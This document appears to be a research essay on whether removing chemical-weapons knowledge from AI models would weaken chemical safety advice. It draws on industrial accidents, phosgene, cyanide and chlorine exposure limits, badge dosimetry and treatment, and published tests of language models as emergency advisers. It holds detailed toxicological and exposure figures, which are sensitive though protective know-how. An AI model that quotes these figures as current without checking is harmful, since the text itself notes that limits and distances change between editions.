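That fact was more useful to the people who designed the unloading area. They had put pipes for incompatible chemicals behind the same gate, with connections that fit the same hose. Someone reviewing that design would need to know which liquids must never mix and consider what happens if a driver makes a mistake. In this accident, the driver tried to reach the connection from both sides of his truck, but the gas drove him back each time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into Chemical Release at MGPI Industries* (2018) includes equipment design and remote shutoffs among the issues. According to Control Global's *A successful post-incident response*, MGPI later did more than the board had recommended and was formally recognized for it.

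Three operators in the control room smelled the gas and went for their emergency respirators, so they evidently knew they needed them. Two could not get to the respirators in their lockers. The third, a trainee, had no locker, and the previous shift had moved his respirator to free up counter space. All three had to run through the cloud without protection.

The outside response went better. According to *Mixed Connection*, published by CTIF, an international association of fire services, firefighters arrived at 8:05 a.m., and at about 8:10 MGPI told them that acid and hypochlorite had probably mixed and made a chlorine-like cloud. Around the same time, the county began telling about 11,000 people to shelter or leave. Only someone at the plant could identify the two chemicals, though any chemist who knew them could have predicted the gas.

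### Cyanide at Film Recovery Systems and Tianjin

There is much less official evidence on cyanide. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board does not appear to have published a full investigation of a cyanide release. None of the investigations in its *Documents*, a public list that runs to mid-2026, has cyanide in its title, though cyanide may have played a part in an accident that the board filed under another name. The best-known American case became public through a criminal trial instead.

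Film Recovery Systems, in Elk Grove Village, Illinois, recovered silver from used X-ray film by soaking it in vats of sodium cyanide solution. Sodium cyanide can give off hydrogen cyanide gas, and the building was poorly ventilated. On 10 February 1983 Stefan Golab, a Polish immigrant who worked at the vats, became ill, collapsed and died of cyanide poisoning. Most of his co-workers were immigrants from Poland and Mexico, and many could not read English. Workers testified that nobody had told them the vats contained cyanide or that the fumes could kill them. They had complained of headaches and nausea, but because they did not know the cause, they could not recognise these as common early symptoms of poisoning. Prosecutors said the company had also removed skull-and-crossbones symbols from some drums.

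In 1985 a judge convicted the company's president, the plant manager and a foreman of murder, and sentenced each to 25 years in prison. An appeals court overturned the verdicts in 1990 because they were legally inconsistent, and the three men pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter in 1993. In November 1983, nine months after Golab's death, OSHA issued its Hazard Communication Standard, which requires employers to label hazardous chemicals, provide safety data sheets and train workers to understand them. The agency had been working on the rule for years, so it was not simply a response to his death, but it addressed the same ignorance of chemical hazards.

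Film Recovery is the strongest case here for the value of a basic hazard fact. If Golab had known that the vats contained cyanide and that its fumes could kill, he would have had good reason to leave when he felt ill, or to refuse the job. A worker in his position today could photograph a drum and ask a language model about it in Polish, but this would help only if the drum still had a label and the model still had information on what cyanide does to people. That is also the first thing a poisoner would want to know, but it is so widely known that removing it would be difficult and would protect almost nobody. Golab's employers already knew of the danger, and their conduct was for the law to remedy.

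On 12 August 2015, a fire broke out at a hazardous goods warehouse belonging to Ruihai International Logistics in the Chinese port of Tianjin, and two huge explosions followed. The official count was 165 dead and 8 missing, most of them firefighters. A State Council investigation concluded in 2016 that nitrocellulose, a flammable material, had dried out and caught fire, and that the fire had then spread to a large stock of ammonium nitrate. The explosions caused the deaths, and cyanide was a secondary danger. The site held about 700 tonnes of sodium cyanide, many times what it was designed to store, and the blasts scattered some of it.

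The first firefighters did not have a reliable list of what was burning. Days later, officials were still struggling to establish what the warehouse had held, because the explosions had destroyed the company's office, and its records did not match those of customs. Specialist troops searched for cyanide, and the authorities had to keep contaminated water from draining into the sea. Knowing how cyanide behaves helps with such a cleanup only once someone has discovered that it is there. Courts later jailed dozens of company staff and officials, and Ruihai's chairman received a suspended death sentence. The company was hiding how much it stored, so better chemical advice would hardly have changed its conduct.

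### What Bayer did not tell its neighbours

Film Recovery's workers and Tianjin's firefighters both lacked information that other people had. The Bayer CropScience explosion is the best documented example of this problem, because Congress questioned both sides under oath.

On the night of 28 August 2008, a waste tank exploded at Bayer's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two employees died, and the fire burned for more than four hours. The tank was about 70 feet from another that held methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984. The MIC tank, which survived, contained 13,800 pounds that night, according to ISHN's *CSB chairman cites process safety problems in August 2008 Bayer CropScience explosion*.

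The explosion was caused by a chemical reaction that ran out of control while operators were restarting the unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) attributes it to a new control system that Bayer had not properly tested, poor training, and operators who bypassed safety devices and fed in pesticide waste before the tank was ready. As at Belle, the danger had become routine. The board's chairman, John Bresland, testified that managers knew the heater was too small and that this regularly forced operators to bypass the devices.

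Emergency responders outside the plant did not know what was burning. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009) records that the dispatcher at Metro 911, the county's emergency centre, asked whether the explosion was in a unit that contained toxic chemicals. The guard answered that he was "only allowed to tell you that we have an emergency." The fire department in the nearby town of Nitro saw a dark cloud approaching and asked what it was. Bayer turned away at least six state and local responders who wanted to enter the plant. Greg Walden, the senior Republican on the panel, said that the company gave no specific information about the chemicals for nearly three hours, and that the sheriff had to rely on a deputy's relative inside the plant for information.

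The fire chief across the river in St. Albans lacked information about the smoke, so he could only assume it was toxic and prepared to tell residents to stay indoors. The county eventually gave that advice to about 40,000 people. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' record of the hearing, Pamela Nixon, a state environmental official, said the lack of information had also frustrated the local poison centre. She added that when residents later asked whether they could eat vegetables from their gardens, the plant manager replied only that people usually wash them first.

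Bayer's president, William Buckner, gave a different account in *Statement of William B. Buckner*. He said the guard reached Metro 911 within four minutes, followed the county's emergency plan and had no instructions to withhold anything. The local fire chief had reported that the dispatcher already knew the location when sending his crew. Within about 45 minutes, Bayer had a direct line to Metro 911 and had sent someone to its office. Buckner also denied that Bayer had delayed its advice to shelter. He said the company's incident commander first judged sheltering unnecessary, then recommended it after 45 minutes because the fire had begun to heat nearby storage bins.

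Both accounts could be largely true. A guard can follow a plan and still leave the fire service uninformed if the plan requires too little of him. Buckner conceded that the early calls had caused confusion, and Bayer later installed a hotline and gave Metro 911 the software it used to model gas clouds. The company also supported a proposal for Metro 911 to order people indoors if it still lacked enough information ten minutes after a similar accident.

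Nobody knows exactly what the neighbours breathed, so Bayer could not have answered every question in any case. It reported that the fire had consumed the toxic chemicals and that its monitoring had found nothing harmful. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the only monitors suitably placed to detect toxic chemicals near the unit were out of service. Two others were working at the fence, but they were more than 800 feet away, not downwind, and unable to detect MIC.

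### The dispute over security information

The argument about secrecy began months later, and Buckner agreed at the hearing that the guard had no reason to think about security rules that night. In January 2009 the board's investigators started asking how much MIC the plant stored and whether it could use safer methods. Bayer then invoked the Maritime Transportation Security Act, a 2002 law meant to protect ports from terrorism. The law covers industrial sites on navigable rivers and restricts "sensitive security information" that could help an attacker. Bayer told the board that many of the documents it had already handed over contained such information, and marked about 2,000 pages as sensitive.

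The board cancelled a public meeting planned for 19 March while it considered the claim, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*. Bresland testified that he and his investigators could lose their jobs if they disclosed protected material.

Bayer had a real security argument, since a tank of MIC is an obvious target. Even the company's critics on the committee accepted that some details of chemical plants need protection. The Coast Guard, which enforces the law, initially agreed with Bayer. In the email exchange *Bayer CropScience visit* (Wey and Kiefer, 2009), Commander Kevin Kiefer told Bayer's Mike Wey that his headquarters thought process and inventory information should count as sensitive. Buckner pointed out that Bayer had given the board the information anyway, that the law obliged the company to mark it, and that none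 of the parties had dealt with such a case before. He also complained that security rules would have kept Bayer from fully defending its safety measures in public.

Bayer had another motive besides security, and it may have come first. Buckner admitted that the company had acted partly from "a desire to prevent that public debate from occurring in the first place." The subcommittee's chairman asked him about a company presentation from 13 January. The only reason it gave for secrecy was that the board might recommend storing less MIC, or none. Buckner confirmed that he had seen it. *Opening Statement* (Stupak, 2009), the chairman's written case against the company, quotes advice from Bayer's lawyers that its use of the label should be "liberal" and cover any equipment, piping or document involving MIC or chlorine. At the hearing, Rear Admiral James Watson of the Coast Guard said that, on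 a quick reading, those instructions fitted none of the law's 16 categories.

The law also encouraged secrecy. A company could face a civil penalty for failing to protect sensitive information, but when a congressman asked about the penalty for labelling too much information as sensitive, Watson did not know of one. AI developers may face a similar imbalance. A developer can expect headlines and lawsuits if its chatbot helps with an attack, but few people will notice if the chatbot gives a water plant a vague answer about a leak.

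According to *Statement of Rear Admiral James Watson* (Watson, 2009), the Coast Guard reviewed the board's draft presentation and raised limited concerns, which the board addressed. Michael Dorsey, a West Virginia emergency official, told the committee that the Coast Guard had cleared everything except the times when workers fill the MIC tank. More than 250 people attended the board's meeting in late April. In October, Congress barred companies from using the label to hide violations, avoid embarrassment or delay the release of information that does not need protection for transport security.

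The public debate that Bayer had wanted to avoid went ahead. At the hearing, the plant's manager defended storing MIC as the safest option, because making it on demand would mean starting and stopping four small units. The company then spent more than $25 million on changes that included cutting its MIC stock, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop making, using and storing MIC. It is hard to say how much of this was due to public pressure and how much to the declining business in older pesticides, but neighbours could hardly have pressed for a smaller stock if they had not known about the tank.

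The episode shows that people can separate dangerous details from useful ones when they review documents individually. It applies less closely to language models, because the filling times concerned one tank at one plant and a model trained on public text would probably never have learned them. Developers who remove knowledge are mostly worried about general facts, such as how a gas harms the body, and the Coast Guard saw no need to withhold those from the people of Institute.

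### The accidents that did not happen

In most of these cases somebody already had the crucial information. The people in danger often lacked local facts, such as the metal in a particular hose or the contents of a burning warehouse, which no model can supply from memory, with or without knowledge removal. Fewer of the missing facts were general. At Festus, people did not know that moisture would jam the valves or that the frozen chlorine could still release gas, and at Film Recovery they did not know that the fumes could kill. A safety adviser's own knowledge might have helped in these cases. The facts about cyanide fumes and escaping chlorine are closer to what a developer would want to remove than the one about corroded valves.

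Accident reports alone cannot provide a percentage for how much knowing a hazard fact protects people. Investigators can estimate from them how often the fact was missing at plants that had accidents, but they also need to know how often it is missing at plants that had none. Suppose 30 of 100 plants with serious accidents lacked a certain fact. The reports would be the same whether 30 percent or 5 percent of all similar plants lacked it. Knowing the fact makes no difference to the accident rate if the figure is 30 percent, but if it is 5 percent, plants that lack the fact have accidents about eight times as often as the others.

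Even the eightfold difference would not prove that knowing the fact prevented accidents, because plants that teach their workers about corrosion probably also replace hoses on time. The first number is also uncertain. Hindsight tends to exaggerate the value of knowledge, while the absence of uneventful days from the record tends to hide it, and there is no obvious reason for the two errors to cancel out.

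Investigators sometimes find that a safeguard worked. At Institute, a steel blanket around the MIC tank shielded it from flying debris and the heat of the fire. Somebody had understood what a damaged MIC tank could do and had planned for it. The blanket appears in an accident report only because something exploded nearby. Luck also helped, because the 5,700-pound waste tank flew in the other direction and never hit the blanket. Better evidence that safeguards work would have to come from ordinary operations, such as records of how often workers reject a wrong hose on delivery or stop a driver at the wrong pipe, but companies rarely publish those records.

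## What safety manuals say about detection, handling and treatment

Safety manuals avoid the hindsight of accident investigations, but a company that fears lawsuits has good reason to print every fact it can think of. So a fact's presence in a manual does not prove that anyone needs it. A better test is whether removing the fact would change the advice or make it impossible to give.

### Exposure limits, smells and sensors

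An exposure limit is the airborne concentration that a rule or guideline allows for a stated time. For each chemical, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, also publishes the concentration it considers immediately dangerous to life or health. The figures below come from the entries *Phosgene*, *Hydrogen cyanide* and *Chlorine* in NIOSH's pocket guide. The chlorine entry is an archived version.

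| | Phosgene | Hydrogen cyanide | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US legal limit | 0.1 ppm, averaged over 8 hours | 10 ppm, averaged over 8 hours | 1 ppm at any moment |
| Immediately dangerous level | 2 ppm | 50 ppm | 10 ppm |
| Smell | musty hay | bitter almonds | pungent, like bleach |

Advice about masks depends on these numbers. For phosgene, NIOSH accepts any respirator with its own supply of clean air up to 1 ppm, and recommends a full facepiece up to 2 ppm. Above 2 ppm, or when the concentration is unknown, it recommends a full facepiece kept at positive pressure, so that any leak blows outwards. A mask may not be enough against hydrogen cyanide, because the skin absorbs it too.

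US legal limits are old, and expert bodies have since recommended much lower ones. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional body, revised its phosgene limit in 2021. OSHA's *Phosgene (Carbonyl Chloride)* lists the ACGIH ceiling as 0.02 ppm, a fifth of OSHA's own limit. The *Phosgene toxicological overview* gives Britain's eight-hour limit as 0.08 milligrams per cubic metre, which is also about 0.02 ppm. For chlorine, the chemical database Haz-Map gives an ACGIH eight-hour limit of 0.1 ppm, while the Chlorine Institute's *Health Hazards* still shows the former 0.5 ppm. Danger levels change too. *Chlorine* (1994), from the CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, records an original danger level of 30 ppm, three times today's. A model that keeps everything it learned about these gases can therefore still give a worker an outdated figure.

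Smell is not a reliable warning of phosgene. Safety documents often give its odour threshold as 0.4 to 1.0 ppm, four to ten times the US legal limit. The National Academies give a range of 0.5 to 1.5 ppm and add that people grow used to the smell. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Information on Options for First Aid and Medical Treatment* (2022), people can smell something above 0.125 ppm but recognise it as phosgene only above 1.5 ppm. That gap could explain how a worker at Belle smelled the gas without knowing what it was.

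The smell of chlorine gives better warning than that of phosgene. The Chlorine Institute puts chlorine's odour threshold at 0.2 to 0.4 ppm, below the legal limit of 1 ppm, so someone who smells it may still have time to leave before the concentration rises much further. However, the smell becomes less noticeable with continued exposure, and the threshold is above ACGIH's newer eight-hour limit. The smell of hydrogen cyanide is a less dependable warning because a sizeable minority of people inherit an inability to detect it. Advice to leave if you smell something is therefore reasonable for chlorine, poor for hydrogen cyanide and dangerous for phosgene.

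Plants therefore rely on instruments and have to choose which range of concentrations to measure. OSHA lists several detector tubes for phosgene, which are glass tubes whose contents change colour when air containing the gas passes through them. One covers roughly 0.01 to 1 ppm, so it can check the newer, stricter limit of 0.02 ppm, but its scale ends below NIOSH's danger level, the same weakness the analysers at Belle had. Another covers about 0.1 to 5 ppm, which makes it more useful during a leak, but it can't check the 0.02 ppm limit.

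### Reading a phosgene badge

People who work with phosgene wear badges that change colour as they take up the gas. A badge measures dose, which the American Chemistry Council's *Phosgene Safe Practice Guidelines Industrial Hygiene and Protective Equipment* (2023) define as concentration multiplied by time:

D = C × T

Multiplying C in parts per million by T in minutes gives a result in ppm-minutes. A worker exposed to the US legal limit of 0.1 ppm for an eight-hour shift gets 0.1 × 480 = 48 ppm-minutes.

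Whether a reading of 48 ppm-minutes is safe depends on which guidance the adviser uses. The American Chemistry Council expects no clinical effect on the lungs below 50 ppm-minutes, so 48 is just inside its lowest band. Between 50 and 150 it expects minor changes, with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) unlikely, and from 150 upwards it considers oedema probable. But the British *Phosgene toxicological overview* puts the onset of lung damage at 30 ppm-minutes, which the same reading exceeds by 60%.

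NIOSH's *Phosgene (CG)*, a card for emergency responders, includes guideline levels meant to protect the general public. The eight-hour level for life-threatening effects is 0.09 ppm, slightly below the US legal limit for a worker's full shift. The guideline levels have to cover children and people who are already ill, so this does not mean that a shift at the legal limit would kill a healthy adult. But it does make "you're under the limit" a bad answer to a worker with a reading of 48. The American Chemistry Council does not consider any steady background level of phosgene safe, and wants an investigation after every exposure.

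A badge also can't show how the dose built up. Ten minutes at 4.8 ppm gives 48 ppm-minutes too, but a worker exposed that way would probably have sore eyes and a cough, and there would be a leak to find.

How someone feels is a poor guide to how much phosgene they have inhaled. Irritation depends mainly on concentration and lung damage mainly on dose, so a worker who is coughing may be in less danger than one who feels fine. In one of the American Chemistry Council's hypothetical cases, a person breathes 5 ppm for three minutes, a dose of only 15 ppm-minutes, and has irritated eyes and airways almost at once. In another, a person breathes 2 ppm for 80 minutes, a dose of 160 ppm-minutes, and feels no irritation but develops oedema hours later.

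A phosgene badge reading can be wrong for reasons that an adviser would have to ask about. It overstates the inhaled dose if the wearer had a respirator on, and it may understate the dose if the badge was under a protective suit or on the back of a hard hat. Other gases such as hydrogen chloride can interfere. Some badges turn pink, which a colour-blind colleague may misread. At extremely high concentrations the colour can change back to white, so a very high exposure might look like no exposure. When nobody can estimate the dose, the American Chemistry Council considers it prudent to assume at least 150 ppm-minutes.

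### Materials, moisture and incompatible chemicals

Much handling advice concerns which materials to keep apart. Phosgene attacks plastic, rubber and many metals when moisture is present, according to NIOSH, which complicates firefighters' usual use of water. NIOSH advises responders to use water spray to reduce the vapour or divert the cloud, but to keep the run-off away from the spilled liquid and never to aim water at the leak. They should also turn a leaking container, if they can do so safely, so that gas escapes rather than liquid, because the liquid expands to several hundred times its volume when it becomes gas. A person who knew only that phosgene is toxic could not work out these instructions.

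Plants store all three chemicals as liquids, so the danger of trapped liquid seen at Belle applies to all three. An engineer needs the boiling point and the pressure to tell whether a pipe holds liquid. Chlorine systems often have expansion chambers to give trapped liquid room to expand.

Cyanide salts give off hydrogen cyanide on contact with acids, as NIOSH warns in its entry for potassium cyanide. Mines therefore keep their cyanide solutions alkaline, and the International Cyanide Management Code, a voluntary programme for gold and silver mining, calls for them to control alkalinity for this reason. But NIOSH lists caustics among the substances incompatible with hydrogen cyanide itself, which can polymerise in a reaction that gives off heat and may become violent. An adviser who remembered only that "alkali makes cyanide safe" could cause an accident by applying that rule to hydrogen cyanide.

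Hydrogen cyanide also becomes flammable in air at 5.6 percent, or 56,000 ppm, which is more than a thousand times NIOSH's danger level. A gas detector set to warn of fire risk would therefore not sound until long after the air had become deadly, so a plant needs a separate toxic gas detector.

The archived *Chlorine* entry lists many common substances that can react explosively with chlorine, including ammonia, turpentine and fuel gas. Of these, ammonia matters most to waterworks, because some add both ammonia and chlorine to drinking water and have to store them apart.

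Some people are exposed to these gases at work without ever having bought any. *Medical Management Guidelines*, from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, warn that welding metal parts cleaned with chlorinated solvents can produce phosgene. A welder whose chest felt tight that evening would have no reason to mention phosgene to a doctor. To give useful advice, which is to remove the solvent before welding, an adviser has to know that this can happen.

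### Why the three poisonings need different treatment

Phosgene injures people in two ways. It forms hydrochloric acid with moisture, which irritates the eyes and throat soon after exposure, but the irritation usually wears off within hours. It also reacts directly with proteins and other molecules in lung cells, setting off inflammation that gradually makes the barrier between blood and air leak. This damage starts as soon as phosgene is inhaled, but the American Chemistry Council notes that no test can predict at that stage who will develop oedema, so the only way to find out is to observe the people exposed.

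Recommended observation times after phosgene exposure vary widely. The American Chemistry Council gives a minimum of eight hours for anyone with a dose of 50 ppm-minutes or more, or an unknown dose. Patients who then have no symptoms, a normal examination and a clear chest X-ray may go home, and doctors should consider keeping the others longer, for example 24 hours. NIOSH cites a recommendation of 12 to 48 hours and warns that symptoms can take up to 72 hours to appear. CDC's *Phosgene*, which is written for the public, says exposed people need monitoring for 48 hours. The sources agree that feeling well at first is little reassurance, and that a shorter symptom-free period usually means a worse injury.

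Phosgene has no antidote. The American Chemistry Council advises patients to rest while they wait to see whether symptoms develop. It bases this on clinical experience and animal experiments, and acknowledges that no study has compared patients who rested with patients who didn't. It advises against routine oxygen, because too much can add to the lung damage, and would give it only when the patient struggles to breathe or blood oxygen falls. For doses of 150 ppm-minutes or more, it draws on a 2017 experiment in large animals to suggest positive airway pressure, in which a mask gently holds the lungs open. It suggests starting this within the first hour, even if the patient has no symptoms.

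Cyanide poisoning develops much faster than phosgene poisoning. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, so a person can suffocate with plenty of it in the blood. The brain and heart fail first, and can do so within minutes of a heavy exposure. The antidote hydroxocobalamin, a form of vitamin B12, binds cyanide so that the kidneys can excrete it. Doctors who strongly suspect cyanide poisoning give it without waiting for a blood test, because the result would come too late. They also give high-concentration oxygen immediately, which the phosgene guidance advises against giving routinely. Nitrites, an older treatment, reduce the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, which is risky for someone who has also breathed smoke. The International Cyanide Management Code calls for mines to keep oxygen and antidotes on site, because an ambulance may not arrive in time.

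Chlorine dissolves in water more readily than phosgene, so much of it reacts in the eyes, nose and throat, and people usually notice the exposure at once. There is no antidote, so doctors support breathing and treat the narrowed airways. The early symptoms can give a false impression that the worst is over. The Chlorine Institute warns that the effects may worsen for several days and wants patients observed as part of the medical response.

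Confusing the treatments for cyanide and phosgene could kill a patient. Cyanide poisoning needs an antidote quickly, and a patient treated for phosgene instead would rest under observation until it was too late to give one. Phosgene's effects can be delayed, so staff who expected them to appear as fast as cyanide's might decide after an hour or two that a patient was safe and send them home.

### How the safety facts compare with WMDP-Chem

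WMDP-Chem, the chemical part of WMDP, contains 412 questions, which Li and colleagues sorted by the kind of knowledge an attacker would need. The last column below compares those categories with what the safety guidance uses.

| Category | Questions | Needed for safety advice? |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of the materials and their properties | 130 | Mostly yes |
| Synthesis | 78 | Rarely |
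| Deployment | 65 | No, apart from properties and health effects |
| Miscellaneous, including mitigation and response | 42 | Partly |
| Sourcing and procurement | 41 | No |
| Analysis and verification | 21 | Partly, for detection |
| Purification | 20 | Rarely |
| Bypassing detection | 15 | No |

The threat model's largest category, general knowledge of a material, is also the one safety advice relies on most. It includes boiling points, densities and reactions with moisture, all of which the guidance above uses. The threat model also lists health effects and even emergency response, which it puts under "miscellaneous" because an attacker might want to anticipate it.

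The remaining knowledge is fairly easy to separate from safety knowledge. A nurse does not need to know how to buy a restricted chemical or hide it from the police. Synthesis is harder to separate, because of cases like the welder's and because a hazard analysis team at a phosgene producer must understand its own process. But that team has the plant's engineers and documents, and would be unwise to rely on what a chatbot learned in training.

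The American Chemistry Council's *Phosgene Safe Practice Guidelines Training and Job Safety* (2022) lists training topics for phosgene workers, including physical characteristics, exposure limits, protective equipment, gas detection, first response and the results of the plant's hazard analyses. Most of these topics have a counterpart in the general and miscellaneous parts of WMDP-Chem, but hardly any have one in the parts on procurement or evasion.

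Safety advice can also use the result of a calculation without including the calculation. In the United States, the standard reference for the first minutes of a transport accident is the *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), published by PHMSA, the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous materials. Argonne National Laboratory's *Development of the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* explains how researchers derived the book's safe distances from accident records, weather data, models of how gases behave and health criteria. A firefighter needs only the distances, so a developer could in principle remove the modelling from a chatbot and leave the table. However, the distances change between editions. PHMSA (2024) revised them for the current one, and NIOSH's phosgene card still lists older ones.

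Because of this overlap, the overall score cannot show whether a model knows only properties and responses or has an ordinary mixture of chemical knowledge. A model that knew every answer in the general and miscellaneous categories and guessed at the rest would get those 172 questions right and about 60 of the other 240 by luck, a score of 56 percent. The unmodified Yi-34B, one of the open models that Li and colleagues tested, scored 54.4 percent. To lower the score to the 25 percent expected from guessing, a developer would have to remove knowledge of the properties as well. Scores for each category would be far more informative.

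These counts are only a rough guide because WMDP-Chem also covers explosives and other chemical weapons, and its category names do not show how many questions concern phosgene, hydrogen cyanide or chlorine. Some "general knowledge" questions may be about nerve agents, which waterworks do not handle.

### Whether general rules are enough

Someone who favours removal could accept all this and still argue that a chatbot need only tell people to get away and call for help, leaving the rest to professionals. Official guidance partly supports this. CDC organises its public advice on phosgene under "get away", "get clean" and "get help", headings that would suit almost any toxic gas. PHMSA's guidebook has a default page, Guide 111, for responders who don't yet know what has spilled. The guidebook also warns against assuming that a gas is harmless because you can't smell it, which covers the most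 dangerous misunderstanding about phosgene without naming the chemical.

General rules are probably most of what a bystander needs in the first few minutes. They are easy to remember under stress, and incorrect details could do more harm than having no details.

If phosgene is released outdoors, CDC tells people to go inside, close the windows and turn off the ventilation. If it is released indoors, CDC tells them to leave the building. Those instructions would suit many gases, but CDC also tells people who can't escape to go to the highest ground possible, which works because phosgene is much heavier than air. Chlorine is also much heavier than air, but hydrogen cyanide is slightly lighter, so high ground doesn't give the same protection against it.

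The rule to "get clean" also has exceptions. The American Chemistry Council says that people briefly exposed only to phosgene gas generally do not need decontamination, and that after a large dose any washing should involve as little physical effort as possible. Washing vigorously could conflict with the advice to rest.

PHMSA intends the general guide only for temporary use, and responders must switch to the specific page once they know the material. The instructions can differ widely between pages. If a tank is on fire, NOAA's *Guide 123* (2024), which covers a group of toxic gases, sets an isolation distance of 800 metres in every direction. Phosgene comes under Guide 125, and the version published by LANUK, a German state environment agency, gives 1,600 metres. A responder who knew only that phosgene is a toxic gas might choose the wrong page and isolate half the correct distance.

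The larger problem with the objection is that whoever answers the call for help still has to know what to do. The doctor must decide whether a patient who feels well can go home, and the poison centre must ask about the badge. On an industrial site, someone has to decide in advance where people should go to get away. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Phosgene Safe Practice Guidelines Emergency Response* (2022), federal rules require emergency plans to cover safe distances and places of refuge. General rules are also of little use before a leak, when an engineer is choosing a sensor or deciding where to store ammonia.

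Professionals have safety manuals, and advocates of removing this knowledge from AI models can fairly say that professionals should use them. The people most likely to lack a manual are those who don't expect to need one, such as staff at a rural clinic that has never seen phosgene or a welder with a cough. Often their first problem is not knowing that they should call for help. Someone who feels fine after breathing phosgene has no reason to call unless they know that symptoms can be delayed.

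## Tests of language models as chemical safety advisers

A rural clinic without a phosgene protocol can ask a chatbot, but that helps only if the answer is right. Researchers have tested language models on emergency advice, hazard analysis and sensor readings, often using models that were already old when the results came out. None of these tests compares a model with a copy that has had the knowledge removed, so they show how competent models are but not how removal affects them. They are still relevant here because removing the knowledge would do little harm if a model's advice was already useless.

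### Advice for emergency responders

The test in *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) comes closest to the accidents described above. It covers 1,035 hazardous materials from the Emergency Response Guidebook and has three tasks: identifying a chemical, advising on an incident that involves it, and answering questions from hazardous-materials exams. One sample scenario is a chlorine leak near a populated area.

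A chemical can be hard to identify because it goes by many names. A truck may display a four-digit UN number, while a database lists a formula or a SMILES string, which spells out a molecule's structure in letters. The researchers drew 100 chemicals at random and asked models to convert between such forms. Twelve of the conversions were between rule-based forms, such as formulas and SMILES, and seven were to or from a chemical's common name. Only an exact match counted as correct, which is a harsh standard. One sample question asks for the SMILES string of C₄H₁₀O, and the only answer marked correct is tert-butyl alcohol. At least six other compounds share that formula, including the ether once used as an anaesthetic.

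In the second task, the models gave advice on fire, health, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid. The 2,400 questions covered 100 chemicals, each written in four rule-based forms. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, compared each answer with the guidebook and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The third task used 865 multiple-choice questions from 46 online quizzes.

The table gives scores in percent, except for the last column, which shows the average error in numbers such as evacuation distances, as a multiple of the correct value.

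| Model | Rule-based names | Common names | Response advice | Exam | Error in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 42.7 | 49.0 | 3.8 |
| ChemLLM | 79.9 | 56.8 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 120.0 |
| Phi-4 | 97.2 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 60.0 | 2.8 |
| Med42 | 88.7 | 61.9 | 50.8 | 58.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | 93.1 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92.4 | 68.0 | 52.7 | 63.9 | 2.0 |

GPT-4o did best overall, but these scores are too low for anyone to rely on such an adviser in an emergency. It's hard to tell from the scores how bad the advice was, because 52.7 percent could mean that about half the answers were perfect and the rest useless, or that nearly all were half right.

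Averaged over the six models, exam accuracy was 75.6 percent on hazard communication and workplace safety, but 46.5 percent on the category that combines chemical safety with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. That category is the most relevant to phosgene and cyanide, but it contains only three of the 46 quizzes. Some of the other questions have little to do with chemicals, such as one about when a driver carrying hazardous goods must check the tyres.

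The models were also bad at giving numbers. When the guidebook's advice included a figure, they gave one of the right kind, such as a distance or a time, in only 20 percent of cases. "Evacuate the area" is much less useful to a fire crew than a distance. When the models did give a figure, Surana and colleagues calculated its relative error:

error = |correct value − model's value| ÷ correct value

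This measure gives too little weight to dangerous mistakes, because the error for an underestimate can never exceed 1, while the error for an overestimate has no limit. If the correct isolation distance for a burning tank of phosgene is 1,600 metres, a model that answered 800 would have an error of 0.5. A model that answered 4,800 would have an error of 2, although its mistake would put fewer people in the path of the gas. GPT-4o's average of 2.0 must therefore include some large overestimates. ChemLLM's average of 120 came from a tendency to overestimate wildly, which could also do harm by tying up crews and emptying streets unnecessarily.

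ChemLLM came last in the exam, although its developers had trained it on about seven million chemistry questions and answers. Surana and colleagues suspect that broad knowledge helps more than specialised training because hazardous-materials work draws on so many subjects. That is plausible, but ChemLLM is also one of the smallest models tested, and its size could explain much of the result.

### What newer models might do

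OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and by the end of 2026 it was several generations old. Nobody appears to have published *ChEmREF* scores for a current model. A current model would probably do far better on the exam, given how much models have improved at science in general. It is less clear whether it would give an evacuation distance without being asked, since that depends on how it tends to answer as well as on its knowledge.

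The most recent related evidence comes from toxicology. *ToxPipe* (Combs, Saddler and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. The test covered 20 chemicals, from well-studied compounds to new ones with almost no data, and included questions from the exams that certify American toxicologists. The institute's experts listed statements that a good answer should contain, and a language model judged the answers against them.

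The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 toxicology databases, government reports and a literature search, but saw no clear benefit over the model alone. Perhaps GPT-5.5's weights already stored most of the information in these sources, or the search may have returned unhelpful passages, since it relied on a much older model to match questions with documents. If the first explanation is right, the knowledge in a current model's weights is already quite useful to someone with a toxicology question. Unlike a toxicologist at a desk, though, a fire crew often doesn't have time to check an answer.

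### Process hazard analysis

Models might be more useful before an accident, when engineers have days to review the models' suggestions. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a common form of process hazard analysis, a team uses guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to ask about flow, pressure and other conditions. For "no flow" in a phosgene line, for example, the team asks what could block the line and what would happen to the liquid trapped behind the blockage.

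In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same piping diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. Each model filled in worksheets dozens of pages long. All four scored above 86 percent for similarity to a worksheet that experts had prepared, but only 19 to 37 percent of the accident scenarios they described were valid.

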